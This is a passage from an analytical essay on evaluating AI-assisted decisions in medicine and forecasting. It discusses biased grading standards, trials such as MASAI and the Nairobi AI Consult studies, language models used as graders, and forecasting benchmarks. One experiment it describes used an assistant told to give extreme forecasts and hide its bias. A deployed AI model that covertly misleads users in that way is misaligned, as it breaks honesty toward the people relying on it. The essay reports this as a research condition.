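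The AI can also influence the standard less directly. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes *diagnostic review bias*, in which people who know that a test was positive search the reference scan harder for signs of disease. Studies usually guard against this by hiding the test result from whoever interprets the standard.

### Who gets a biopsy

A biopsy, in which a doctor removes tissue to examine under a microscope, is among the most reliable standards for checking a diagnosis. But doctors mostly biopsy people already suspected of having a disease. This causes *verification bias*, because studies that rely on biopsies miss the cases nobody suspected.

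Suppose ten women in a screening programme have cancer. An AI flags seven of them and a doctor also flags seven, but only five women are on both lists. If the clinic takes biopsies only from women the AI flagged, its records will show seven cancers. The AI will seem to have found all of them and the doctor only five. If the study counts women without a biopsy as healthy, the two cancers that only the doctor spotted will count as false alarms by the doctor.

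*Diagnostic value of C-reactive protein to rule out infectious complications* reviews studies of a blood test that doctors use after abdominal surgery, and it found this problem in most of them. Only patients with raised blood markers or suspicious symptoms had a scan, which the review calls *partial verification*. The studies relied on later check-ups for the other patients. Using different standards for people with positive and negative results is called *differential verification*.

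Researchers can't ethically take biopsies from thousands of apparently healthy people, but they can follow everyone long enough to find most of the important missed cases.

### The standards in order

The following order runs roughly from the most independent standard to the least:

| Standard | How the AI can still affect it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | By influencing who has one | Misses disease that nobody suspected |
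| Later disease | Very little, if everyone has the same follow-up | Takes years, and some of the disease is new |
| Death or recovery | Very little, if the AI doesn't affect how it is recorded | Depends on much besides the decision, and deaths are often rare |
| Experts who haven't seen the AI's output | Through patient records that the AI helped to shape | Experts disagree and may share the AI's errors |
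| Experts who have seen the AI's output | By persuading them | Incorporation bias |
| A language model as judge | Through errors it shares with the AI | Its preferences may match what the AI taught |

A more independent standard can be less useful. Death is about as independent as a standard can be, but a study of sore throats would need an enormous number of patients to measure the quality of treatment by deaths. Researchers often have to choose between a standard that the AI may have influenced and one that barely changes with the decisions they want to study.

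### Cancers that appear between screenings

The Swedish MASAI trial judged screening mainly by cancers diagnosed afterwards. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports its final results. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms (breast X-rays) read with or without AI. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. According to Lund University, the AI gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

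The researchers counted *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a negative screening, either before the next one is due or within two years. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* reports that these make up around 30 percent of cancers in screened women. Radiologists missed some, while others were invisible on the mammogram or grew quickly afterwards.

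A woman who later finds a lump will usually see a doctor regardless of how the AI classified her mammogram. Cancers diagnosed between screenings (interval cancers) therefore reveal cases that both the AI and the radiologists missed, which biopsies at the time of screening can't do.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
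| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection rates come from an earlier analysis of the trial, which *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarises. That analysis also found that AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent.

The rate of interval cancers was 12 percent lower with AI, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI if they could rule out an increase of 20 percent or more, and the result met that standard. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI-supported reading doesn't miss many more dangerous cancers, though it doesn't establish that AI-supported reading misses fewer.

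The improvement in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it is harder to interpret. The trial calculates it as

sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

With AI, sensitivity is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5 percent. If the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78 percent because of the extra cancers found at screening. AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would not have caused symptoms within two years.

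Some of the extra cancers would probably have become dangerous later, and finding them early may save lives. Others might never have caused harm, which would make them cases of *overdiagnosis*, and the women would have had treatment they didn't need. The European panel considers a benefit more likely than overdiagnosis because most of the extra cancers were small but invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. A biopsy can confirm that a tumour is cancer, but it can't show what the tumour would have done if nobody had found it. Comparing the two groups at later screenings and over many years would help settle the question.

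### Doctors who work without the AI again

MASAI measured radiologists with the AI switched on, so it can't show what they learned from the AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied how doctors who have become used to an AI perform without it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes suspicious growths. Four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen, then used it only on certain days as part of a randomised trial.

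The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
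|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The rate at which doctors detected adenomas without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points between the two periods (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). No AI graded the doctors, so they couldn't improve this figure by adopting the AI's preferences. But the study has no count of missed adenomas, so the comparison is fair only if patients in both periods were equally likely to have one.

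That is uncertain, because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, in the middle of the study. This freed capacity for patients on waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which lowers the expected detection rate, but more of them were men, which raises it. Adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the result, but the researchers couldn't adjust for differences they hadn't recorded.

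The colonoscopies done with AI are another reason for caution. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by an average of 8.1 percentage points. If the doctors had only become worse at working without AI, they should have done at least as well with it as they had before it arrived. But with AI they found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, compared with 28.4 percent before it arrived. Chance or a change in the patients could explain the difference.

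Budzyń and colleagues suggest another explanation. If using AI makes doctors worse at working without it, trials that compare the same doctors with and without AI will exaggerate its benefit. In their data, AI seems to add 2.9 points in the later period, even though detection with AI was no better than detection had been in the earlier period.

The decline also varied widely. The rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent for the five female doctors and from 25.2 to 22.4 percent for the 14 male doctors. Centres that began with high rates fell the most, which can happen by chance after an unusually good period. The average number of advanced adenomas, the most worrying type, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy.

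In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, sees several reasons not to conclude that AI alone caused the decline. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a different study, by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study's findings a "reassuring signal". The Polish result is a good reason to test doctors without AI, but weak evidence of how much skill they lose.

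### What a test of AI training would need

The Polish doctors used AI as an aid, whereas Go professionals study with an engine and then play without it. The closest medical equivalent would be a trial that teaches doctors with AI and then tests them without it on cases with biopsy results.

Suppose trainees judge whether each of 100 skin growths is cancerous, and the AI that teaches them is right about 85 of them. The numbers of correct answers might be:

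| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| On the 85 growths the AI judges correctly | 62 | 78 |
| On the 15 growths the AI misjudges | 8 | 3 |
| Total correct according to biopsy | 70 | 81 |
| Total in agreement with the AI | 69 | 90 |

The trainees now judge 11 more growths correctly when graded against the biopsies, but 21 more when graded against the AI. Because there are only two possible answers, a trainee who is wrong about a growth that the AI misjudges must agree with the AI. The biopsies show that the trainees improved but also picked up some of the AI's mistakes. Researchers should therefore report results separately for cases that the AI gets wrong.

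To show that the AI caused the gain, the trial would also need a control group that studied the same growths and learned the biopsy results without seeing the AI's answers. A second test some months later would show whether the gain lasted. But biopsied cases include only growths that someone found suspicious, so they can't test whether trainees have become better at noticing what others overlook.

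### Fewer errors in Nairobi, but similar recoveries

Primary care clinicians seldom have a biopsy to confirm a diagnosis, and most of their patients have infections, pain or other complaints that often improve whatever the clinician does. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of AI Consult in 15 Nairobi clinics run by the company Penda Health. The tool used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes during a visit. It showed green for no concern, yellow for a possible problem, and red with a warning that the clinician had to acknowledge.

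Penda randomly gave about half of its clinicians access to the tool. The study covered 39,849 visits, and 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits from the written records. They didn't know which clinicians had used AI, or that the study was about AI. In the main period, the physicians found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. The reduction in treatment errors amounts to about seven fewer visits with such an error in every 100.

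Eight days later, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group reported not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39 percent of patients answered the follow-up call. The reports also reflected what patients wanted, not just how they were treated. Patients were less likely to seek care elsewhere when a physician judged that they had received inappropriate medicine (7.9 percent against 12.3 percent).

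Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested the tool in a trial designed to measure patient outcomes (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). They randomised 103 clinicians and analysed 9,347 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis. Two physicians reviewed each reported event without knowing whether the clinician had used AI.

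Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the other group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. But physicians who reviewed 2,000 of the records gave clearly better ratings to the AI group's diagnoses, notes and treatment plans.

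Both results could be right. Suppose AI prevents seven treatment errors per 100 visits, as in the earlier study, and one in 50 of those errors leads to treatment failure. The failure rate would then fall by only 0.14 percentage points. Agweyu and colleagues designed their trial to detect a much larger fall, from 2 percent to 1 percent. Their result makes a large benefit to patients unlikely, but it doesn't show that the physicians were wrong about the quality of care.

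The physicians' ratings could also partly reflect better notes. By the end of the study by Korom and colleagues, clinicians with AI wrote a median of about 600 characters per patient, compared with 490 for clinicians without it. If a clinician asks about fever but doesn't record the answer, a reviewer may think the question was never asked. A tool that prompts the clinician to write it down will then appear to have improved the examination.

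### Language models that rate clinicians who used one

Korom and colleagues also had two of OpenAI's newer language models, GPT-4.1 and o3, rate the visits using the same instructions as the physicians. This is close to circular, because OpenAI also developed the model that advised the clinicians. The company funded the study and took part in the analysis as well. The table shows how much lower the error rate was for clinicians with AI, according to each rater.

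| Type of error | Physicians | GPT-4.1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 31.8% | 46.5% | 46.4% |
| Choice of tests | 10.3% | 9.9% | 13.7% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 19.4% | 16.4% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 21.5% | 19.1% |

The models agreed with physicians at least as well as physicians agreed with each other. On a five-point scale for history and examination, GPT-4.1's ratings were within one point of a physician's in 87.0 percent of cases, compared with 77.8 percent for two physicians. Cautious raters do well on this measure, because someone who gave every visit a 3 would be within one point of every 2, 3 and 4. Korom and colleagues also measured agreement on whether there was an error at all, using kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.28 for GPT-4.1 and a physician, and 0.26 for two physicians.

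Korom and colleagues acknowledge that Goodhart's law may explain why the measured effects were larger when models graded the notes. Clinicians had revised their notes until one language model stopped flagging problems, and the grading models were similar to that one. The gap was widest for history and examination, where the wording and completeness of the notes probably matter most.

But the models' ratings could also be closer to the truth. When a rater makes random mistakes about which visits contain errors, the difference between two groups looks smaller than it is. The physicians disagreed so often that their ratings must have contained a lot of noise. If the models were more consistent, their ratings would show a larger effect even without any bias.

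The study's safeguards can't distinguish these explanations. The most important safeguard was using physicians as well as models, and using two models showed that the result wasn't specific to one model. But the reported agreement rates combine visits with and without AI, so they don't show whether the models were more lenient than the physicians only towards clinicians who had used AI.

One of the study's findings about learning depends entirely on grades from AI Consult, the tool the clinicians were learning from. The share of visits in which its first response was red fell from 45 to 35 percent among clinicians who could see the warnings, but stayed between 45 and 50 percent among those for whom the tool ran silently. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes before the AI pointed them out.

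The clinicians clearly learned something, because the first response came before any advice on that part of the visit. But part of what they learned may have been what triggers a GPT-4o warning. Penda also told clinicians how often they left warnings unresolved and how they ranked against colleagues, which made the AI's assessment an explicit target.

The physicians' ratings provide some support for the AI's verdicts. The physicians found treatment errors in 68 percent of visits that ended with a red signal for treatment, 54 percent of those that ended with yellow and 34 percent of those that ended with green. But the colours had no clear relation to the physicians' ratings for the choice of tests. A stricter test of learning would be to switch off the tool for clinicians who had used it and have physicians compare their visits with those of clinicians who had never had it.

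### The same care plans under different standards

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) applied several standards to the same decisions at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Health workers examined each patient and wrote a care plan, then revised it after receiving advice from a language model. A physician independently examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both versions of the plan without being told which was which.

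| Standard | Effect of the AI's advice |
|---|---|
| Health workers' own opinion | Helped them provide better care in 95% of visits |
| Academic physicians reading the records of 59 patients | Plans with an error fell by 15.8 percentage points |
| Treating physicians, same 59 patients | Fell by 3.6 points (not significant) |
| Treating physicians, 450 patients | Fell by 0.9 points (not significant) |
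| Laboratory tests for three conditions | No significant change in wrong treatment |

The laboratory tests came closest to ground truth. The researchers offered tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary infections to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not anyone had suspected these conditions, which greatly reduced verification bias. After receiving the AI's advice, health workers added 27 anaemia tests, of which only one (3.7 percent) was positive. The researchers' own broad testing found anaemia in about 11 percent of patients. But the AI also led workers to drop 30 malaria tests that would have been negative, along with one that would have been positive.

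The study doesn't prove that the academic physicians were misled by better paperwork. The 59 patients weren't a random sample, and the confidence intervals for the two groups of physicians overlap. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with high blood pressure, for whom the AI recommended more treatment. The academic physicians had more training and may have better understood the long-term risks, while the treating physicians had met the patients and may have known that they wouldn't keep to a stricter treatment.

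Abaluck and colleagues also had GPT-5 rate the plans for potential harm. It rated far more plans as harmful than the treating physicians did, but its ratings showed only a small and statistically insignificant benefit from the AI's advice. A language model therefore doesn't always give better ratings to people who have used one.

The treating physicians could guess which plan was AI-assisted somewhat more often than chance, and they tended to prefer the plan they believed was assisted. Adjusting for these guesses hardly changed the results. Other studies could easily copy this check, which is useful because hiding the label doesn't help much if the text still shows recognisable signs of AI use.

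### Choices with several defensible answers

In the blood pressure cases, one physician may start medication immediately, while another may repeat the measurement and treat the patient's more urgent complaint first. Even with better records, we can't tell from one patient's outcome who was right, because nobody sees what would have happened under the other plan. A randomised trial can compare the two approaches on average, but running one for every decision in primary care would be impractical.

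Researchers therefore often rely on panels. *METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn’s disease)*, the protocol for a study of two scans for bowel inflammation, describes a dilemma with this approach. A panel that sees the results of the scans under study may give them too much weight, but without them it may lack information it needs for a correct diagnosis. One solution is for the panel to record its opinion before seeing the results and make its final decision afterward. Researchers could then measure the results' influence by how often the panel changes its mind. The protocol rejects this method as too slow and expensive for a large study.

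Agweyu and colleagues had a panel of experts review 1,000 of the AI's red warnings with the AI's output in view. The experts rated 92 percent of the warnings as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but judged clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice to be justified in only 28 percent of cases. The experts had read the AI's argument, which may partly explain their low opinion of the clinicians' decisions. Asking other experts what they would do, without showing them the warning, would test this.

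Blinding prevents reviewers from favouring a group because they know it used AI. Several reviewers average out individual mistakes, which matters when they agree as little as they did in Nairobi. But a panel can't recover symptoms that a clinician failed to record, or correct a mistake that all its members share with the AI. Penda's instructions to the AI included summaries of clinical guidelines. A panel that follows the same guidelines will approve of the AI's advice even where the guidelines are wrong.

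A panel can also mistake a matter of preference for an error. If 60 percent of physicians would prescribe a drug and 40 percent would wait, a clinician who learns from an AI to prescribe it will get better marks on average, although both choices are defensible. To avoid this, the panel could list every acceptable plan for a patient before seeing the clinician's choice, and count a plan as an error only if it isn't on the list. Switching from one acceptable plan to another would no longer count as an improvement, but replacing a dangerous plan with a safe one still would.

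## Forecasting and the questions that events resolve

Forecasts can be graded by what happens, without a biopsy or a panel of experts. If someone estimates the chance that gasoline will cost more than $4 a gallon next April, the published price settles the question, and an AI that advised the forecaster can't change that price. If the forecaster and the AI make the same mistake, both get worse scores.

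The most common way to score a probability is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.60 scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 0.50 always scores 0.25.

The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If the true chance is q and the forecast is p, then

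expected score = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term depends only on how uncertain the event is, so it is the same for every forecaster. The rest is the squared distance between the forecast and the true chance.

Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.65. A person estimates the chance at 0.60, sees a model's forecast of 0.80, and revises the estimate to 0.75.

| Forecast | Distance from the model | Expected Brier score |
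|---|---|---|
| Person before advice, 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.2300 |
| Person after advice, 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.2375 |
| Model, 0.80 | 0 | 0.2500 |

The person has moved three quarters of the way to the model's forecast and become less accurate. The original forecast of 0.60 was too low, as the model's forecast indicated, and any new forecast between 0.60 and 0.70 would have been an improvement, but the person moved too far.

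One question isn't enough to show this, because the event happens 65 percent of the time, and whenever it does, the worse forecast of 0.75 gets the better score. Events are an independent standard, but they are so noisy that the person would have to answer about 1,500 independent questions like this one before the average difference of 0.0075 was twice its standard error.

### A good assistant and a deliberately poor one

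*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model helps people forecast. The researchers recruited 1,152 people online and kept 991 after excluding those who failed an attention check or never used the assistant they were given. In November 2023, everyone estimated six numbers for the end of December, including a stock index, the number of migrants reaching Europe across the Mediterranean, and the computing power of the Bitcoin network (its hash rate).

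The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three assistants. Two used GPT-4 Turbo, one of the strongest models at the time. The researchers told one of these two to reason like a *superforecaster*, a person with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, and the other to ignore past trends, take extreme positions and hide its bias. The control group had a much weaker model that was told not to give forecasts.

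Because the answers were numbers, the study scored each estimate by its distance from the true value instead of using a Brier score. It capped extreme errors and expressed the rest in standard deviations of the control group's errors.

| Error (lower is better) | Weak model | Superforecasting assistant | Poor assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person, six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Average person, without the Bitcoin question | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
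| Group's median, six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Group's median, without the Bitcoin question | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

People with the superforecasting assistant were 24 percent more accurate than the control group, and people with the poor assistant were 28 percent more accurate. The difference between the two assistants could easily be due to chance. Without the Bitcoin question, the gains were 41 percent with the superforecasting assistant and 29 percent with the poor one, a significant difference. The researchers had not planned to drop that question, so they treat this result as exploratory.

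When the researchers asked both assistants for forecasts directly, the poor assistant was further from the truth on all six questions. Its estimate of Mediterranean arrivals was 471 percent too high, compared with 20 percent for the other assistant. Its users did barely better than the control group on that question and worse on the rouble's exchange rate.

The poor assistant's users gained most where people had little idea of the scale of the answer. Many participants misjudged the Bitcoin network's computing power by several orders of magnitude, and some seem to have confused it with the price of a bitcoin. The poor assistant's estimate was 57 percent too high, which is still useful to someone whose own guess is thousands of times too small. But the better assistant's estimate was only 49 percent too low, and its users gained nothing on this question. Schoenegger and colleagues don't know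 why. They suggest that discussing numbers with a capable model may help people think, whatever the quality of its forecasts. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

No AI decided the right answers, so the gains in accuracy on these six questions are real. It is less certain how far they generalise, because the study had 991 people but only six outcomes, and removing one outcome changed which assistant looked better. The control group also had an assistant, so the experiment doesn't compare people who have a strong model with people who have none.

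### What happens to the crowd

The median of many people's forecasts is usually more accurate than most of the individual forecasts, because their errors partly cancel. Advice from a shared model can weaken this effect even when it makes every individual more accurate. If the true chance is 0.65 and two people forecast 0.45 and 0.85, each is off by 0.20, but their average is exactly right. If both adopt a model's forecast of 0.80, each is off by 0.15, and so is their average.

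Schoenegger and colleagues tested for this harm by comparing the groups' medians, and the results were mixed. The group with the poor assistant had the most accurate median across all six questions, but the least accurate when the Bitcoin question was excluded, with nearly twice the control group's error. The superforecasting assistant didn't make the median worse in either comparison.

The study's figures suggest that forecasts became more alike, although it didn't report this directly. On all six questions, errors varied less with either assistant than in the control group. Fewer wild guesses alone could explain this, and that kind of convergence would be good. In Go, the variety of corner patterns also shrank, but there was no independent evidence that the new ones were better.

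Mixing people and models may preserve more of the benefit. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes an experiment by Abels and Lenaerts in which groups of 2 to 16 did best when they contained both. Individual models were more accurate than individual people, but the people differed more from one another. That advantage depends on the people forming their own views first.

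### Stronger models and skills that last

Later experiments have used newer models but few participants. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) studied 78 people in 26 teams, 14 of which had one of four language models. It scored individual forecasts with the Brier score and sorted the people with a model into those who adopted its answer with little thought, those who used it to check a guess of their own, and those who reasoned back and forth with it. The study links success more to people's own abilities than to their model's test scores. But people chose how to work with the model, and abler people may have chosen differently, so the comparison can't show which way is best.

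None of this shows what people learn. Schoenegger and colleagues never took the assistant away from their forecasters, so they measured gains only while people had help, as the MASAI trial did with radiologists. There is still no good evidence on whether forecasters keep any of the benefit without the assistant.

A separate group of 30 people in the 2026 experiment worked with a "Socratic" model that withholds its answers. Researchers could build on this to study learning by randomly assigning people to a Socratic model, an ordinary one or none for several months, and then having everyone forecast new events alone. Small differences take many questions to detect, so the study would need hundreds of people and a long list of varied events.

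### Where AI forecasters stand

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses questions based on published statistics and others taken from prediction markets and similar platforms. *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that the gap was 0.017 by April 2026.

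In July the institute announced that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which often concern one-off events, so there are fewer past statistics to look up.

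The superforecasters in this comparison made their predictions in 2024, and the latest models have answered none of the same questions. The institute adjusts scores for question difficulty to compare them, and says the comparison becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment, which employs superforecasters and has a commercial interest in the answer, rightly objects in *Not So Fast* that predictions from 2024 can't show who would win today.

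The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem by giving a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of ten AI bots the same questions in the same week. For a question that resolves "yes", the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

Zero is a tie. The history of these contests comes from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

| Season | Bots' average score against professionals |
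|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means the bots typically gave about 18 percent less probability to what happened. A score of −0.26 means a shortfall of 0.3 percent, which is far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer.

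Two features of the contest matter for circularity. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. It also chose the ten bots by their results on other questions, because choosing them by their results on the shared questions would have favoured lucky bots.

Bots also do well in open competition. In August 2026 they held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, including first, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with the AI forecasting company Preseen.

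These results give people a reason to listen to AI forecasters that doesn't depend on an AI's evaluation of itself. An ordinary person who moves their forecast toward that of one of the best systems will usually become more accurate. An expert who is already as good as the model gains only if the two make different errors. Averaging their forecasts reduces the expected squared error by a quarter if their errors are equally large and have a correlation of 0.5, but it doesn't help if the expert has learned to make the same errors as the model.

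### Answers that leak and questions that overlap

Waiting for events takes months, so researchers often run *backtests*, in which they ask a model about past events and try to restrict it to what people knew beforehand. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that this often fails. A search for "wuhan", limited to pages from before December 2018, returned prominent results about the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the pandemic. Models also sometimes know about events after their official cutoff date.

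The choice of questions can also reveal their answers. If someone in 2025 asks whether a war will begin before 2036 and already knows the answer, the answer must be yes. Paleka and colleagues found that the answers to at least 3.8 percent of the questions in one collection and 10 percent in another could be inferred this way.

An experiment on people would have the same problems. If a participant asks an assistant about a past event, the assistant may tell them what happened, and their Brier score will show an improvement they would not get on a real forecast. Schoenegger and colleagues avoided this by asking about future events and giving the assistants no internet access.

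Live tests are safer than backtests but often too small. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a system that scored 0.108 in a backtest, compared with 0.111 for superforecasters. Its live test covered only 64 markets, which the system's developers acknowledged was too few to distinguish its accuracy from that of the market consensus.

A long list of questions may contain little information if the same event decides many of them. If the differences between two forecasters' scores have a correlation of 0.1 across every pair of questions, 100 questions provide about as much information as nine independent ones. Metaculus gives some related questions less weight for this reason.

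Overlapping questions also reward gambling. Paleka and colleagues give the example of forecasting American politics before an election that could go either way. Suppose every question depends on who wins. An honest forecaster answers 0.50 throughout and scores 0.25. A gambler picks a winner, answers 0.95 or 0.05 to match, and scores 0.0025 half the time and 0.9025 the other half. The gambler's average is much worse, but they have an even chance of ranking first. A proper scoring rule encourages honesty when forecasters want the best average score, but not when only first place counts.

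### When a model decides what happened

Some questions turn out to have no clear answer. In spring 2026 Metaculus annulled 30 of its 327 questions. A question about the average price of gasoline is easy to resolve from official figures, but whether a government has "banned" a product may depend on whether the reader counts a partial ban.

Researchers increasingly use language models to write questions and to decide how they resolved, because people can't do this for thousands of questions. This can bring back the circularity, because a person who has learned from a model may also have learned how it interprets ambiguous questions.

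Suppose a model wrongly resolves five of 100 questions as "yes". A forecaster who learned from that model read the wording the same way, and so gave those five a probability of 0.90. The forecaster's penalty on each of the five is 0.01, but it would have been 0.81 if the question had been resolved correctly. The five mistakes improve the forecaster's average score over all 100 questions by 0.04, which is more than twice the gap between superforecasters and the best models in April 2026. Someone who gave 0.50 on the same five questions would gain nothing.

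Researchers can reduce the risk by naming a data source in advance, as ForecastBench does for its questions on published statistics. When a question requires judgment, people who haven't seen the forecasts can check a random sample of the model's decisions and all the doubtful ones.

### Grading forecasts before the event

No one can yet score a forecast about the year 2100 against the outcome, and events will never show how many people would have died in a pandemic under a policy the government didn't adopt. For such questions, *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing skilled forecasters into separate teams and rewarding each person for coming close to the other team's median.

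The idea is that if you expect the other team to work hard and forecast honestly, your best estimate of their answer is your best estimate of the truth. The researchers admit that this isn't guaranteed. In their example, three people must estimate deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize only if they agree. They could all say zero, all say 100 million after a quick web search, or all say 500 million after serious work. Each answer is stable because anyone who departs from it alone loses the prize. If everyone knows that at least one person will always do the serious work, only 500 million remains stable.

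Reciprocal scoring did well in an experiment with 1,284 people, who forecast ten quantities such as oil prices and vaccinations in June 2021. One group expected to be scored against events, a second expected to be scored by closeness to a panel of superforecasters, and a third expected no scoring. The researchers then compared everyone's forecasts with what happened. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the third. On another measure, which used the full range of each person's forecasts, the second group did slightly worse than the first.

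This is good evidence because the forecasts were ultimately checked against events. But people made them before chatbots were in general use, and the mathematical argument for the method assumes that each forecaster has independent information centred on the truth. That assumption fails when both teams consult the same model. Asking a chatbot also resembles the quick web search in the example, because it gives an easy answer that everyone can expect to agree on.

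The method can then give forecasters a worse score for reporting what they know. Suppose a model gives an event a 30 percent chance, and the other team's median is 29 percent because most of its members asked the model. A forecaster with good evidence that the true chance is 10 percent would score better by answering 29 percent. Karger and colleagues anticipated a similar problem with private information and recommended large teams. If each member of a team of 50 has an independent 10 percent chance of finding a fact, the chance that nobody finds it is only 0.5 percent. That calculation fails if all 50 rely on the same search by the same model.

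Forecasters can also agree and be wrong when no AI is involved. In August 2020, Karger and colleagues had two teams of proven forecasters estimate how 13 policies would affect deaths from COVID-19 in the United States. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. But their combined median forecast for deaths in 2020 was about 280,000, and the actual figure was just under 379,000.

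### Prices and models as stand-ins

Another substitute is to score forecasts against the current price in a prediction market, where traders lose money if they are wrong. These prices are hard to beat. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined 527 forecasters on ForecastBench and found that 442 had done worse on market questions than the price they were shown, and that none had done demonstrably better.

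A market price is independent of a model only if the model hasn't influenced the traders. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports a company founder's claim that the company's AI turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi. As more traders use such systems, prices will more often match the forecasts of people who learned from the same systems. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model can also copy market probabilities from its training data or a search, which makes comparisons between the model and the market circular.

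The remaining option is to score people directly against a model's forecast. This is quick and costs almost nothing, and the best models have earned some trust on short-range questions. Whether the stand-in is a panel, a price or a model, the expected score is

(forecaster's error)² + (stand-in's error)² − 2 × forecaster's error × stand-in's error

averaged over many questions. If the two sets of errors are unrelated and the stand-in's average out to zero, the last term disappears. The stand-in then ranks forecasters correctly, just as events do. If both learned from the same model, their errors tend to have the same sign, and the last term improves the forecaster's score.

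The example from the start of the section shows the effect. The true chance is still 0.65, and the other figures are invented.

| Standard | Score for 0.60, before advice | Score for 0.75, after advice | Verdict on the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event itself, on average | 0.2300 | 0.2375 | Harmful |
| Panel without the model, median 0.66 | 0.0036 | 0.0081 | Harmful |
| Panel that used the model, median 0.76 | 0.0256 | 0.0001 | Helpful |
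| Market where many traders used the model, price 0.74 | 0.0196 | 0.0001 | Helpful |
| The model's own forecast, 0.80 | 0.0400 | 0.0025 | Helpful |

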